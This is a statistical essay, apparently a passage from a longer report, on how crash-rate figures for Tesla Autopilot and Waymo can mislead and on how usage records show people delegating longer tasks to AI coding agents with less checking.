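Based on the totals, the crash rate fell 39%, from 1.33 crashes per million miles before Autosteer to 0.81 after. But NHTSA counted 18 pre-Autosteer crashes in cars for which it counted no pre-Autosteer miles, which made driving before Autosteer look more dangerous than it was. For cars with a gap between mileage readings, it left out the miles driven in the gap, which totaled 2.6 times the pre-Autosteer miles it counted for those cars.

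Among the 5,714 cars with exact records, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Including the cars with a gap, and assigning half of the missing miles to each side, gives about 0.72 before and 0.75 after, which is practically no change. Splitting the missing miles equally is only a guess, since Quality Control Systems found that the gaps were not random. In *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2019) also tried a more realistic estimate of the mileage. Bishop concluded that, if the analysis was correct, Autosteer made "little or no difference" to the rate of airbag crashes (quoted in Morgan's 2019 reply).

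The 59% rise is not a reliable measure of Autosteer's effect either. It comes from 13% of the cars and 96 crashes, and the two rates differ by only a little over two standard errors by Bishop's estimates. Quality Control Systems also doubted the data because, in its statistical model, cars became less likely to crash the more miles they covered. The firm suggested that cars might have covered fewer miles because they were off the road for repairs. The comparison also left out cars wrecked before Autosteer became available.

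Other safety features could have biased the comparison in Autosteer's favour. Tesla had introduced automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, so some of the pre-Autosteer miles were driven without them. The Drive noted that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found that such features alone reduced frontal collisions by 40%. NHTSA could have asked Tesla for data on the same models without Autopilot, a natural comparison group, but it did not. Insurance records showed a smaller effect. Quality Control Systems cites a Highway Loss Data Institute study in which cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims, with no significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

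The 40% figure was probably wrong when NHTSA published it, so it is a poor example of a correct figure that became wrong because people believed it. It was also out of date for new buyers, since the data ended in July 2016 and Tesla announced substantial changes to Autopilot's hardware that October. Owners who heard that the government had "vindicated" Autopilot may have used it more or watched it less, but nobody appears to have compared them with owners who hadn't heard this.

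### Why motorway miles flatter Autopilot

In 2018, Tesla began publishing quarterly safety reports with the average number of miles between crashes with Autopilot engaged and without it. The average was always higher with Autopilot. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, converted these averages into crash rates for the 11 quarters to March 2021. On average, the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower than the rate for Teslas driven without it but with active safety features on, such as automatic emergency braking.

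Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where cars crash less often per mile. In a study that recorded everyday driving, roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, accounted for 93% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of miles with active safety features alone. A separate study of 3,500 American drivers showed about 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

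These numbers are enough to calculate how much of Autopilot's advantage comes from the roads. If *q* is the crash rate on freeways and *f* is the share of miles on freeways, the overall rate is

$$R = q\,[f + 2.01(1-f)]$$

The bracket equals 1.07 when *f* is 93% and 1.71 when *f* is 30%. A system that made no difference to safety on any road would therefore appear to cut crashes by 37%, just because of where drivers switched it on.

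Goodall used the same ratio to estimate what each rate would have been if 28% of miles had been on freeways, as in the larger study. For the first quarter of 2021, the adjustment raised Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles, and the rate without Autopilot from 48.8 to 49.5. Across all quarters, Autopilot's average advantage shrank from 43% to 10%, and in two of the 11 quarters Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate.

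Even the remaining 10% may not be an effect of Autopilot. Drivers often switch it off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, so they do some of the riskiest freeway driving themselves. After a driver switches Autopilot off, Tesla counts a crash against it only if the impact comes less than five seconds later. If drivers avoid using Autopilot in bad weather, its record also includes fewer miles in those conditions. Age also skews comparisons between Teslas and ordinary cars, because Tesla owners are disproportionately aged 50 to 70. Goodall estimated that adjusting for age would raise the reported crash rates by about 11%.

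The adjustment for roads also has weaknesses. The 93% and 30% figures come from a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, much of it conducted around Boston. Its data date from early 2018, before Tesla's first safety report, and Goodall acknowledges that drivers' habits may have changed since. If the reports encouraged owners to use Autopilot on city streets, the true freeway share would be below 93% and the adjustment would be too large.

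Such a change in habits would also make Tesla's unadjusted figure worse. If the freeway share of Autopilot miles fell from 93% to 60%, the formula predicts a crash rate 31% higher, with the same software and equally careful drivers. The first-quarter rate of 23.9 would become 31.3. Until November 2022 drivers used Autopilot almost only on freeways, so the share of miles on harder roads had plenty of room to grow. Tesla's reports did not divide the miles by road type, so a reader could not tell that change from a real decline in safety.

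### Tesla's revised reports

In January 2023 Tesla replaced all of its past figures, saying it had found crashes counted twice, invalid mileage records and events in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2023) compared the old figures with the new ones. For Autopilot, the corrections to individual quarters ranged from a 10.8% reduction to a 12.7% increase.

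The comparison group changed much more. Earlier reports had split driving without Autopilot by whether active safety features were on. The new ones combined the two groups, and the combined rate closely followed the old rate for driving without the features. In the first quarter of 2021, the old rates were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102.2 without them, and the revised combined rate was 101.6. For the same cars, drivers and roads, Autopilot's advantage that quarter rose from 51% in the old report, which compared it with driving with the features on, to 79% in the new report, which compared it with all driving without Autopilot.

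A combined rate so close to 102.2 would mean that people drove nearly all those miles with the features off. That is hard to believe, because Teslas switch on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive. Researchers who inspected 659 cars of various makes in for servicing found front crash prevention switched on in 93%. Goodall suspects that the revised rates leave out some driving with the features on, but could not confirm this from what Tesla had published. In eight of the 11 quarters, the combined rate was higher than both of the old rates. An average of the two could not be higher than both, so Tesla must also have changed which crashes or miles it counted.

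Tesla no longer showed the original rates, so researchers recovered them from earlier papers and an internet archive. Goodall's figures end in December 2023 and provide little evidence about the safety of Tesla's current software. But they show that a published safety comparison could appear to improve greatly when only the definition had changed.

### Drivers' attention

A crash rate for a driver-assistance system measures the car and its driver together. If the system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers catch 99.9% of them, there will be one crash per million miles. If drivers catch 99.8%, there will be two. A drop in attention too small for most drivers to notice could therefore double the crash rate.

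Investigators have blamed poor supervision for individual crashes. Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, said of the Florida crash that Tesla had let the driver use Autopilot outside the environment it was designed for, and that the system gave the driver "far too much leeway" to pay attention to other things. A reassuring figure could make both problems more likely, but NHTSA published the 40% figure after this crash, so it cannot have caused either one here.

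A system's design can encourage inattention even without published statistics. Euro NCAP's *Automated Driving 2018* (2018), a safety rating of a Tesla Model S, reported that Autosteer gave the impression that the car was in full control and the driver did not need to do anything. It warned that this might make drivers less engaged. These were judgements from track tests, not measurements of how owners behaved.

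Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2023) describes a driver who knew that the car was their responsibility but had not read all of Tesla's warnings. According to Tesla, Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph because of the type of road, but the driver pressed the accelerator to stay at 60 mph and ran a stop sign, despite an alert that the car would not brake. Tesla was defending itself against press criticism, so its account is not neutral. Still, a driver who skips the warnings may well skip the safety reports too, and judge Autopilot mainly by using it.

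The effect of published crash rates on attention is hard to study because drivers might look away from the road more often after several uneventful months, whether or not they had ever seen a crash rate. Filming the same drivers over time could show whether their attention declined. To attribute any of the decline to a published figure, researchers would also have to vary who saw the figure, as Yin and colleagues did with stated accuracy in their dating experiment.

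### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo publishes the crash record of its driverless cars on its Safety Impact Data Hub website. Through June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death. Waymo counts every crash, regardless of fault.

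The human benchmark starts with police crash reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then makes several adjustments:

- **Location.** Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so Waymo gives each area the same weight in the human benchmark as it has in Waymo's own mileage.
- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo must report even minor crashes, but drivers never report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this.
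- **Vehicles, not crashes.** Waymo compares vehicles involved in crashes per mile, because two human-driven cars that hit each other count as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

The result does not depend heavily on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag inflates, and the reduction in those crashes is also 82%.

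Waymo accounts for location, which addresses the kind of problem Goodall found in Tesla's reports, but other differences remain. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes sense for estimating Waymo's effect on current traffic but sets a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver would. Lin and colleagues point out that Waymo holds the detailed mileage data needed for such a comparison but also has an interest in the result. But Waymo lets other researchers download the crash and mileage data, and its release notes link to earlier versions, so readers can see when the method changes (Waymo, 2025).

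The size of the reduction varies between cities, largely because the human benchmark does.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
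| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be 73%. That overall figure could fall several percentage points if Waymo grew fastest in places like Los Angeles, even if its cars kept driving as well as they do now in every city where they already operate.

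### Growth since 2025

Waymo began taking passengers onto California freeways in November 2025, after years of testing there. By November 2026 it offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo publishes crash comparisons only for the five areas where it has driven enough miles, which do not include Miami.

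Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction after 220 million. Because this figure averages over all miles to date, it changes slowly. If the number of injury crashes had doubled in the three months to June 2026, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only to about 79%.

The two latest updates allow a separate estimate for April through June. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives Waymo's estimate that it had avoided 707 injury crashes by the end of March. By the end of June, the estimate was 841. If Waymo did not revise its earlier counts, the miles driven in those three months had 80% to 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, allowing for rounding. These results show no sign that growth had made the published figure wrong.

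As Waymo grows, each trip that nobody would otherwise have taken adds some crash risk, however safe the car is. Waymo argues that overall driving would have to increase by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes. This understates its case for trips that replace human driving, because at an 82% lower rate, each human mile would have to be replaced by more than 5.5 Waymo miles before injury crashes increased. The calculation assumes that the 82% reduction also applies to the new trips, which is less certain on unfamiliar kinds of road.

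### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo first paused its freeway rides in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter links the pause to a recall over how the cars detected such zones. In June, Waymo filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed freeway work zones. It changed the system and began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

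On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department said the cars' repeated entries into zones where people were working posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

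Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, though the order applied only in California. It continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its taxis kept running on city streets. In a statement that Potter quoted, the company said it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway driving.

Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated". Its crash record gives no reason to doubt that the cars are much safer than human drivers overall. The recall report counts the incursions but does not give the miles driven or a comparable rate for human drivers. People sometimes drive into closed work zones too, so the count does not show that Waymo's cars do it more often.

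But three harmless incursions are weak evidence that such incursions are safe. If each independently had a 63% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of no collisions. The DMV also had evidence that the problem persisted after Waymo took corrective action for the incidents in May.

### What an average over all miles can show

The incursions could not have lowered Waymo's published figure, because entering a closed work zone without hitting anything does not count as a crash. The data also ended before the November incidents and before any of the freeway rides Waymo had offered since resuming that service in July. A reader who took the 82% as evidence about those rides was relying on data from earlier driving.

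Even if the incursions had led to crashes, the average would have barely changed. Suppose one mile in every 1,000 passed through a construction zone, and injury crashes there were 20 times as frequent as Waymo's overall average. Adding that risk to the published record would reduce the benefit from 82.1% to 81.8%, so the headline figure would still be 82%. The average is useful for estimating how many injuries Waymo prevents across a city, but highway workers need to know how often the cars enter closures.

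Waymo says its comparison covers surface streets, meaning all roads other than freeways, because it has driven only "limited miles" on freeways. It is unclear from the hub whether the total of 271.3 million miles includes those freeway miles. If it does, Waymo is comparing some relatively safe freeway driving with a benchmark for more dangerous streets, as Tesla's reports in effect did.

This would affect the headline figure much less than it did for Autopilot. If 10% of Waymo's miles were on freeways, and human drivers crashed half as often there, a matched benchmark would give a reduction of about 81%. But freeway driving has so little influence on the average that the average is almost useless for judging safety on freeways.

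The types of crash that Waymo avoids are another reason for caution. Over the whole record, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had seven with pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93, and nine with cyclists, compared with 65. These three types make up nearly two-thirds of the injury crashes avoided, but freeways have no ordinary intersections and few pedestrians or cyclists. The reduction is about 67% for all other crashes together, and 48% for rear-end crashes, which are common on freeways.

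These percentages are still large, but they are not estimates for freeways, where speeds are higher and traffic flows differently. Waymo's cars could be safer than human drivers by the same margin there. Lin and colleagues argue that conclusions from a comparison like this apply only to the conditions it matched, and that extending them requires more evidence. They list road type among the conditions researchers need to match.

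Constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles, according to Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was interviewed for *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026). The published rate reflects help from remote staff, who give the cars extra information in confusing situations. It would no longer describe the service if that help became less available, for instance because the fleet grew faster than the staff.

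### Whether the record justified the expansion

Waymo's published figure would be performative if the company or its regulators had relied on it when they opened freeways to its cars, and freeway driving had then changed the crash rate. The record through June shows no such change. Some evidence suggests that the company or its regulators relied on the figure, but it is incomplete.

Waymo uses the record to win public support. When Waymo launched the hub in September 2024, The Washington Times (2024) described it as an attempt to gain customers' trust. Potter reports that the company has pointed to its safety record in earlier disputes. In its post on the 270-million-mile results, Waymo (2026) wrote, "As our operations scale, so does the positive safety impact". That is true only if the additional driving is also safer than human driving.

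Waymo keeps its formal deployment decisions separate from the crash record. Before releasing a new version of its system, it prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The crash record is a check on that process afterwards. But Waymo writes on the hub that good results build confidence that its process "will yield similar safety impact results as Waymo expands into new areas". This is the closest its public statements come to using the record as a reason to expand, and it is an argument about the quality of the process. Waymo does not claim there that low crash rates on city streets prove its cars are safe on freeways.

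Waymo had other reasons to expand. It had tested on freeways for years, and a taxi service that avoids them is slow for many longer trips. The trips riders request also affect the mix of driving, whatever the company's crash rate. Showing that the published record made a difference would require documents from the decision itself, such as a permit application in which Waymo offered the surface-street results as evidence for freeways, or an approval in which a regulator accepted them. The public statements show only that Waymo promoted the record while it was expanding.

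In November, by contrast, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless taxis from California freeways because of what had happened there, despite a favourable average. It let them keep driving on the city streets that Waymo's benchmark covers. Waymo plans to publish separate results for freeways once it has driven enough miles on them, but it cannot add driverless freeway miles in California while the ban lasts.

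## Usage records from AI assistants and coding agents

Each user of an AI assistant decides many times a day which tasks to give it, much as Waymo and its regulators decide which roads its cars use. Records kept by the companies that run these assistants show people giving AI systems longer tasks and approving fewer of the systems' actions by hand. It is much less clear whether this has made failures more common, and none of the company studies tested whether published reliability figures contributed to the change in use.

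### Longer tasks for Codex

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, runs commands and edits software to do a job its user has described. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, studied the company's coding agent, Codex. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users gave Codex at least one task that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share who gave it at least one task of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

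Johnston and colleagues used a language model to estimate, from users' requests, how long each task would take a person without AI. They did not time anyone doing the tasks. Their sample was a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. These users may not be typical, and the estimates do not cover business accounts.

The measure also rises when people simply use Codex more, because it counts each user's longest task in the month. If a share *q* of requests are that long, the chance that someone who sends *n* requests includes at least one is

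$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If all users were alike and their mix of tasks had not changed, each would have had to send about 14 times as many requests to raise the eight-hour share from 2.1% to 25.6%. The rise in the one-hour share would have required only 2.8 times as many requests, which would have raised the eight-hour share to just 6%. Growth in volume could explain both changes if requests rose about 15-fold and three in ten users never had an hour-long task to send, but a shift toward harder tasks seems more likely.

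The number of people using Codex each week also rose more than fivefold between January and June 2026. If the number of individual accounts grew at that pace, the number of people sending eight-hour tasks grew roughly 60-fold.

Some users also ran several agents at once, which makes it harder to watch any of them. In one week of June 2026, about 36% of individual users ran at least two agents at the same time. Among OpenAI's staff, 28.6% ran five or more. Johnston and colleagues measured how much people delegated but not how often Codex succeeded, so their study can't show whether the harder work led to more failures.

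### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users by default to approve each action, but they can let it run without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced people also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions of experience. A turn is the work Claude does between one prompt and the next.

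Approvals and interruptions are things users do in the software, so counting them does not require a model's judgement. But the analysis compares people with different amounts of experience, who may have differed from the start. It covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted Claude Code more than most people from their first week, while people who tried it and gave up appear only among the beginners.

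Anthropic argues that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, since each prompt set off about ten actions on average, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), and someone who has to approve ten actions in a row may well stop reading them. Nobody has measured how many errors each kind of checking catches, so we don't know whether supervision weakened.

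But users often interrupt for reasons other than catching errors. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, users were supplying corrections or missing technical context in 32% of them, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those proportions hold at every level of experience, interruptions of the first kind rose only from 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also need to interrupt more because their tasks are harder.

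Other companies build their own agents on Claude through its API, which lets software send requests to the model directly. Anthropic had Claude examine nearly a million individual actions by these agents. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both percentages are upper limits because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, though people may also have reviewed work later, outside the records.

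Suppose users of the made-up system from earlier sections are less involved in hard tasks and therefore catch only 60% of failures on them, compared with 80% on routine ones. If the share of tasks that are hard rises from 5% to 32.75%, the share of all tasks with uncaught failures rises from 0.39% to 1.44%, or 3.7 times its original level. If users caught the same share of failures on both kinds of task, it would rise to 2.7 times its original level.

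### Why people check less

Users may check less because they trust their agents, but also because agents can produce more than they have time to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

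Checking less can also be a sensible choice for the worker and a bad one for the employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking the result. If the worker hands it over, the chance that the finished task is right is

$$p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi\,p_w$$

where $p_a$ is the chance that the system gets it right, *φ* is the chance that the worker notices an error, and $p_w$ is the chance that the worker then does the task correctly by hand. The second term is the benefit of checking. It shrinks as the system improves, while the effort of checking stays the same.

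A more reliable system can lead to worse work. Suppose a worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and is poor at spotting the system's errors. With the payoffs in the paper's illustration, and if working by hand takes modest effort, the worker does every task by hand when the system is right 65% of the time. Once the system is right 70% of the time, the worker hands every task to it and doesn't check the results, so the share of tasks done correctly falls from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues assume that the worker knows exactly how reliable the system is. An accurate published figure could therefore have the same effect on someone who had underestimated the system.

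### Success rates when users choose the tasks

In *Economic primitives*, the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) estimated how success varies with task length, using a million chat conversations and a million API records from one week of November 2025. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed to do it alone. Anthropic then grouped the records by type of work, using a standard US list of job tasks, and fitted a straight line to the success rates.

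In the API records, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of more than five hours. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, the success rate fell more slowly, and the line would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. That estimate assumes the trend stays linear well beyond most of the data.

Claude succeeded at 67% of chat tasks overall and 49% of API tasks, even though the chat tasks were longer, averaging 3.1 hours of human work against 1.7. The gap partly reflects what counts as a task. Each API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, whereas a chat user can correct Claude over several turns. If those corrections explain much of the gap, the 67% figure would not apply to someone who stopped correcting Claude.

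METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, produces similar estimates from a fixed set of tasks. In its software tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 50% success on tasks about two hours long. Anthropic points out that its users choose what to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rate overstates what the model can do across all tasks. Anthropic also warns that these data might show no improvement when a model gets better, because users may bring it harder versions of similar tasks.

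On the API line, the success rate falls by about 3.3 percentage points for each extra hour of human work. If a new model raised success by five points at every task length, and the average task then grew by an hour and a half, the measured rate would stay about the same. Users would be getting more done, but the published rate would not show the model's improvement.

Sorting results by type of work only partly solves this problem. "Correcting errors in software" can mean fixing one line or rebuilding a large program. The rate for a type of work can therefore drift because the tasks of that type have become harder.

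These estimates also depend on Claude's judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, and describes the measures as accurate in direction but not exact. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that METR compared Claude's time estimates with the known times from an earlier study of programmers and found a correlation. This suggests that Claude can tell which tasks take longer, but it is weaker evidence that Claude can tell how long they take. If Claude's estimates were all twice the true times, the correlation would be just as strong, but the 50% point for API tasks would be 1.75 hours instead of 3.5.

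### Skilled users and visible failures

People who are good at working with AI may see more failures because they attempt more. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined conversations with OpenAI models from May 2023 to July 2025, taken from a public collection of transcripts that users had shared in return for free access. Removing two large batches of near-identical prompts left 20,969 conversations. Potts and Sudhof used a Claude model to rate how skilfully each person used the AI, which they call fluency, and how complex the task was on a five-point scale. They then used several models to detect signs of failure.

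Potts and Sudhof call a failure visible if the user reacts to it, for instance by correcting the AI, and invisible if the user does not object. The figures below are their results converted into shares of all conversations.

| | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Any sign of failure | 64% | 24% |
| Visible failure only | 38% | 3% |
| Invisible failure only | 14% | 21% |
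| Both kinds | 12% | under 1% |

The most fluent users had signs of failure in nearly three times as many conversations as the least fluent, but most of the difference was failures they noticed. It is less certain that they missed fewer errors. Conversations with only invisible failures were less common among them, but including conversations with both visible and invisible failures brings the share to 26% for the most fluent users and 21% for the least fluent.

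When Potts and Sudhof accounted for task complexity and conversation length, greater fluency went with more success. More fluent users' harder tasks therefore seem to explain much of their higher failure rate. Potts and Sudhof's way of counting failures probably explains some of it too, because they count a conversation as a success only if it contains no sign of failure. A conversation in which the user spots an error and gets it fixed counts as a failure, while one in which the user accepts a wrong answer may count as a success.

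The ratings of fluency and complexity also come from the same transcripts, so a long, involved exchange could make the user look skilled and the task look complex. The newest model in the data was GPT-4.1-mini, so the 64% and 24% are of little use as estimates for current systems. The comparison between users is more likely to still hold. It also shows a problem for developers who estimate failures from complaints, because users who stop checking will complain less and the system will seem to have improved.

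### Harder work with more success

Other records suggest that people can give AI systems harder work and supervise them less without getting worse results. Anthropic's autonomy study found that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because the system made fewer mistakes.

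Claude judged both the difficulty of those tasks and whether they succeeded. If it treated users' objections as a sign of failure, fewer interventions would have made the sessions look more successful. This effect is unlikely to explain a doubling, but it could have exaggerated the improvement. Anthropic's staff also know the product unusually well.

The expertise study, which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, uses a stricter measure. A session counts as a "verified success" only if Claude judges that the user achieved the goal and the transcript contains firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, success rates rose over the seven months for people in software jobs and for everyone else.

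The average value of the work also rose by 27%. Anthropic estimated this value from what each job would cost on a freelance marketplace, using real job advertisements as a guide. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while data analysis and writing roughly doubled to about 20%. A simple job can be worth a lot, so the tasks may not have become harder. If they did, the models and their users improved enough to more than make up for it.

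Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above, after adjusting for the type and value of the work. If novices grew from 10% to 30% of sessions and everyone else succeeded 30% of the time, the overall success rate would fall from 28.5% to 25.5% even if neither the model nor anyone's behaviour changed. The direction of cause is also uncertain here, because Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user.

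Long-standing chat users also do better. In *Learning curves*, the March edition of its Index, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow type of task, and about 4 when Anthropic also allowed for the model, country and purpose of use.

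These users succeeded more often even though their work required more education. They were also less likely to hand over a whole job with little discussion, although the auto-approval figures for Claude Code might suggest the opposite. Experience may have taught them to use Claude well. But people who got poor results may have left before the six months were up, and early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with.

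### How new users can hide a harder mix

The same report shows that the average chat task became slightly simpler. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the education needed to understand users' prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would have needed to do the work fell by about two minutes. Personal questions, such as those about sport and home maintenance, rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. Anthropic attributes this partly to an influx of more casual users.

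An average like this can fall even while every existing user moves to harder work. Suppose existing users of the made-up system raise their share of hard tasks from 5% to 15%, while four newcomers join for every existing user. If each newcomer does as many tasks as an existing user but only 1% of them are hard, the overall share of hard tasks falls from 5% to 3.8%.

| Group | Share of all tasks | Hard tasks | Failure rate |
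|---|---|---|---|
| Existing users, before | 100% | 5% | 1.45% |
| Existing users, after | 20% | 15% | 2.35% |
| New users | 80% | 1% | 1.09% |
| Everyone, after | 100% | 3.8% | 1.34% |

The overall failure rate falls from 1.45% to 1.34%, even though the rate for existing users rises by more than half. A firm that adopted the system early would see more failures in its own work just as the developer published a lower rate.

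Claude's users fit part of this pattern. In the February sample, prompts took almost one more year of education to understand for each additional year since the user had signed up. But that comparison doesn't show whether people's tasks became harder or early adopters had brought hard tasks all along. The average also fell for other reasons. Programmers moved some of their work from chat to Claude Code, and students in some countries were on holiday.

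Claude Code's longest turns may show the same dilution. The autonomy study tracked the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. This length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February. If newcomers had contributed half of all turns, none of them very long, the published figure would have been the length that two in a thousand of existing users' turns exceed, which is shorter than their own 99.9th percentile. The figure could therefore have fallen even while existing users' turns kept getting longer. Anthropic suggests that the larger user base may explain the fall, as may people returning from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

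Following the same accounts over time would settle much of this. Wilmers and colleagues followed Anthropic's employees this way and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But the study measured output at one unusual company, not how hard the tasks were or how often the AI failed.

### METR's missing tasks

Users' expectations can distort even a randomised trial. In early 2025 METR paid experienced open-source programmers to work on their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the new data were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping.

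The raw results suggested that AI now saved time. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

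Randomisation could not correct for this, because it happened only after programmers had chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose ten tasks are equally long, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. The average saving is 18.5%, but if programmers withhold those three tasks, the trial will measure 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

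A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing tasks and programmers. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, compared with about 6% overall in the unadjusted data, but deliberately used assumptions that favoured a large effect. Any such adjustment is uncertain because the tasks that matter most are missing from the data.

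METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members would have taken without AI. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. This method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but the staff members still chose the tasks, so the result applies to the work they thought worth giving to Claude.

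The trial measured speed, not failures, and its selection was unusual in that it removed the tasks on which AI helped most. A trial of reliability could have the same problem. If people come to depend on an AI system for their hardest work, they may refuse to join a study that might take it away, and the remaining volunteers will have easier or more routine tasks than users in general.

### What caused the change in use

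People who stay with a coding agent may come to trust it because they have seen it work. Over the same months, developers released better models, redesigned their products and published new test scores. All of these could lead users to delegate more, and they occurred together in the data from the company studies.

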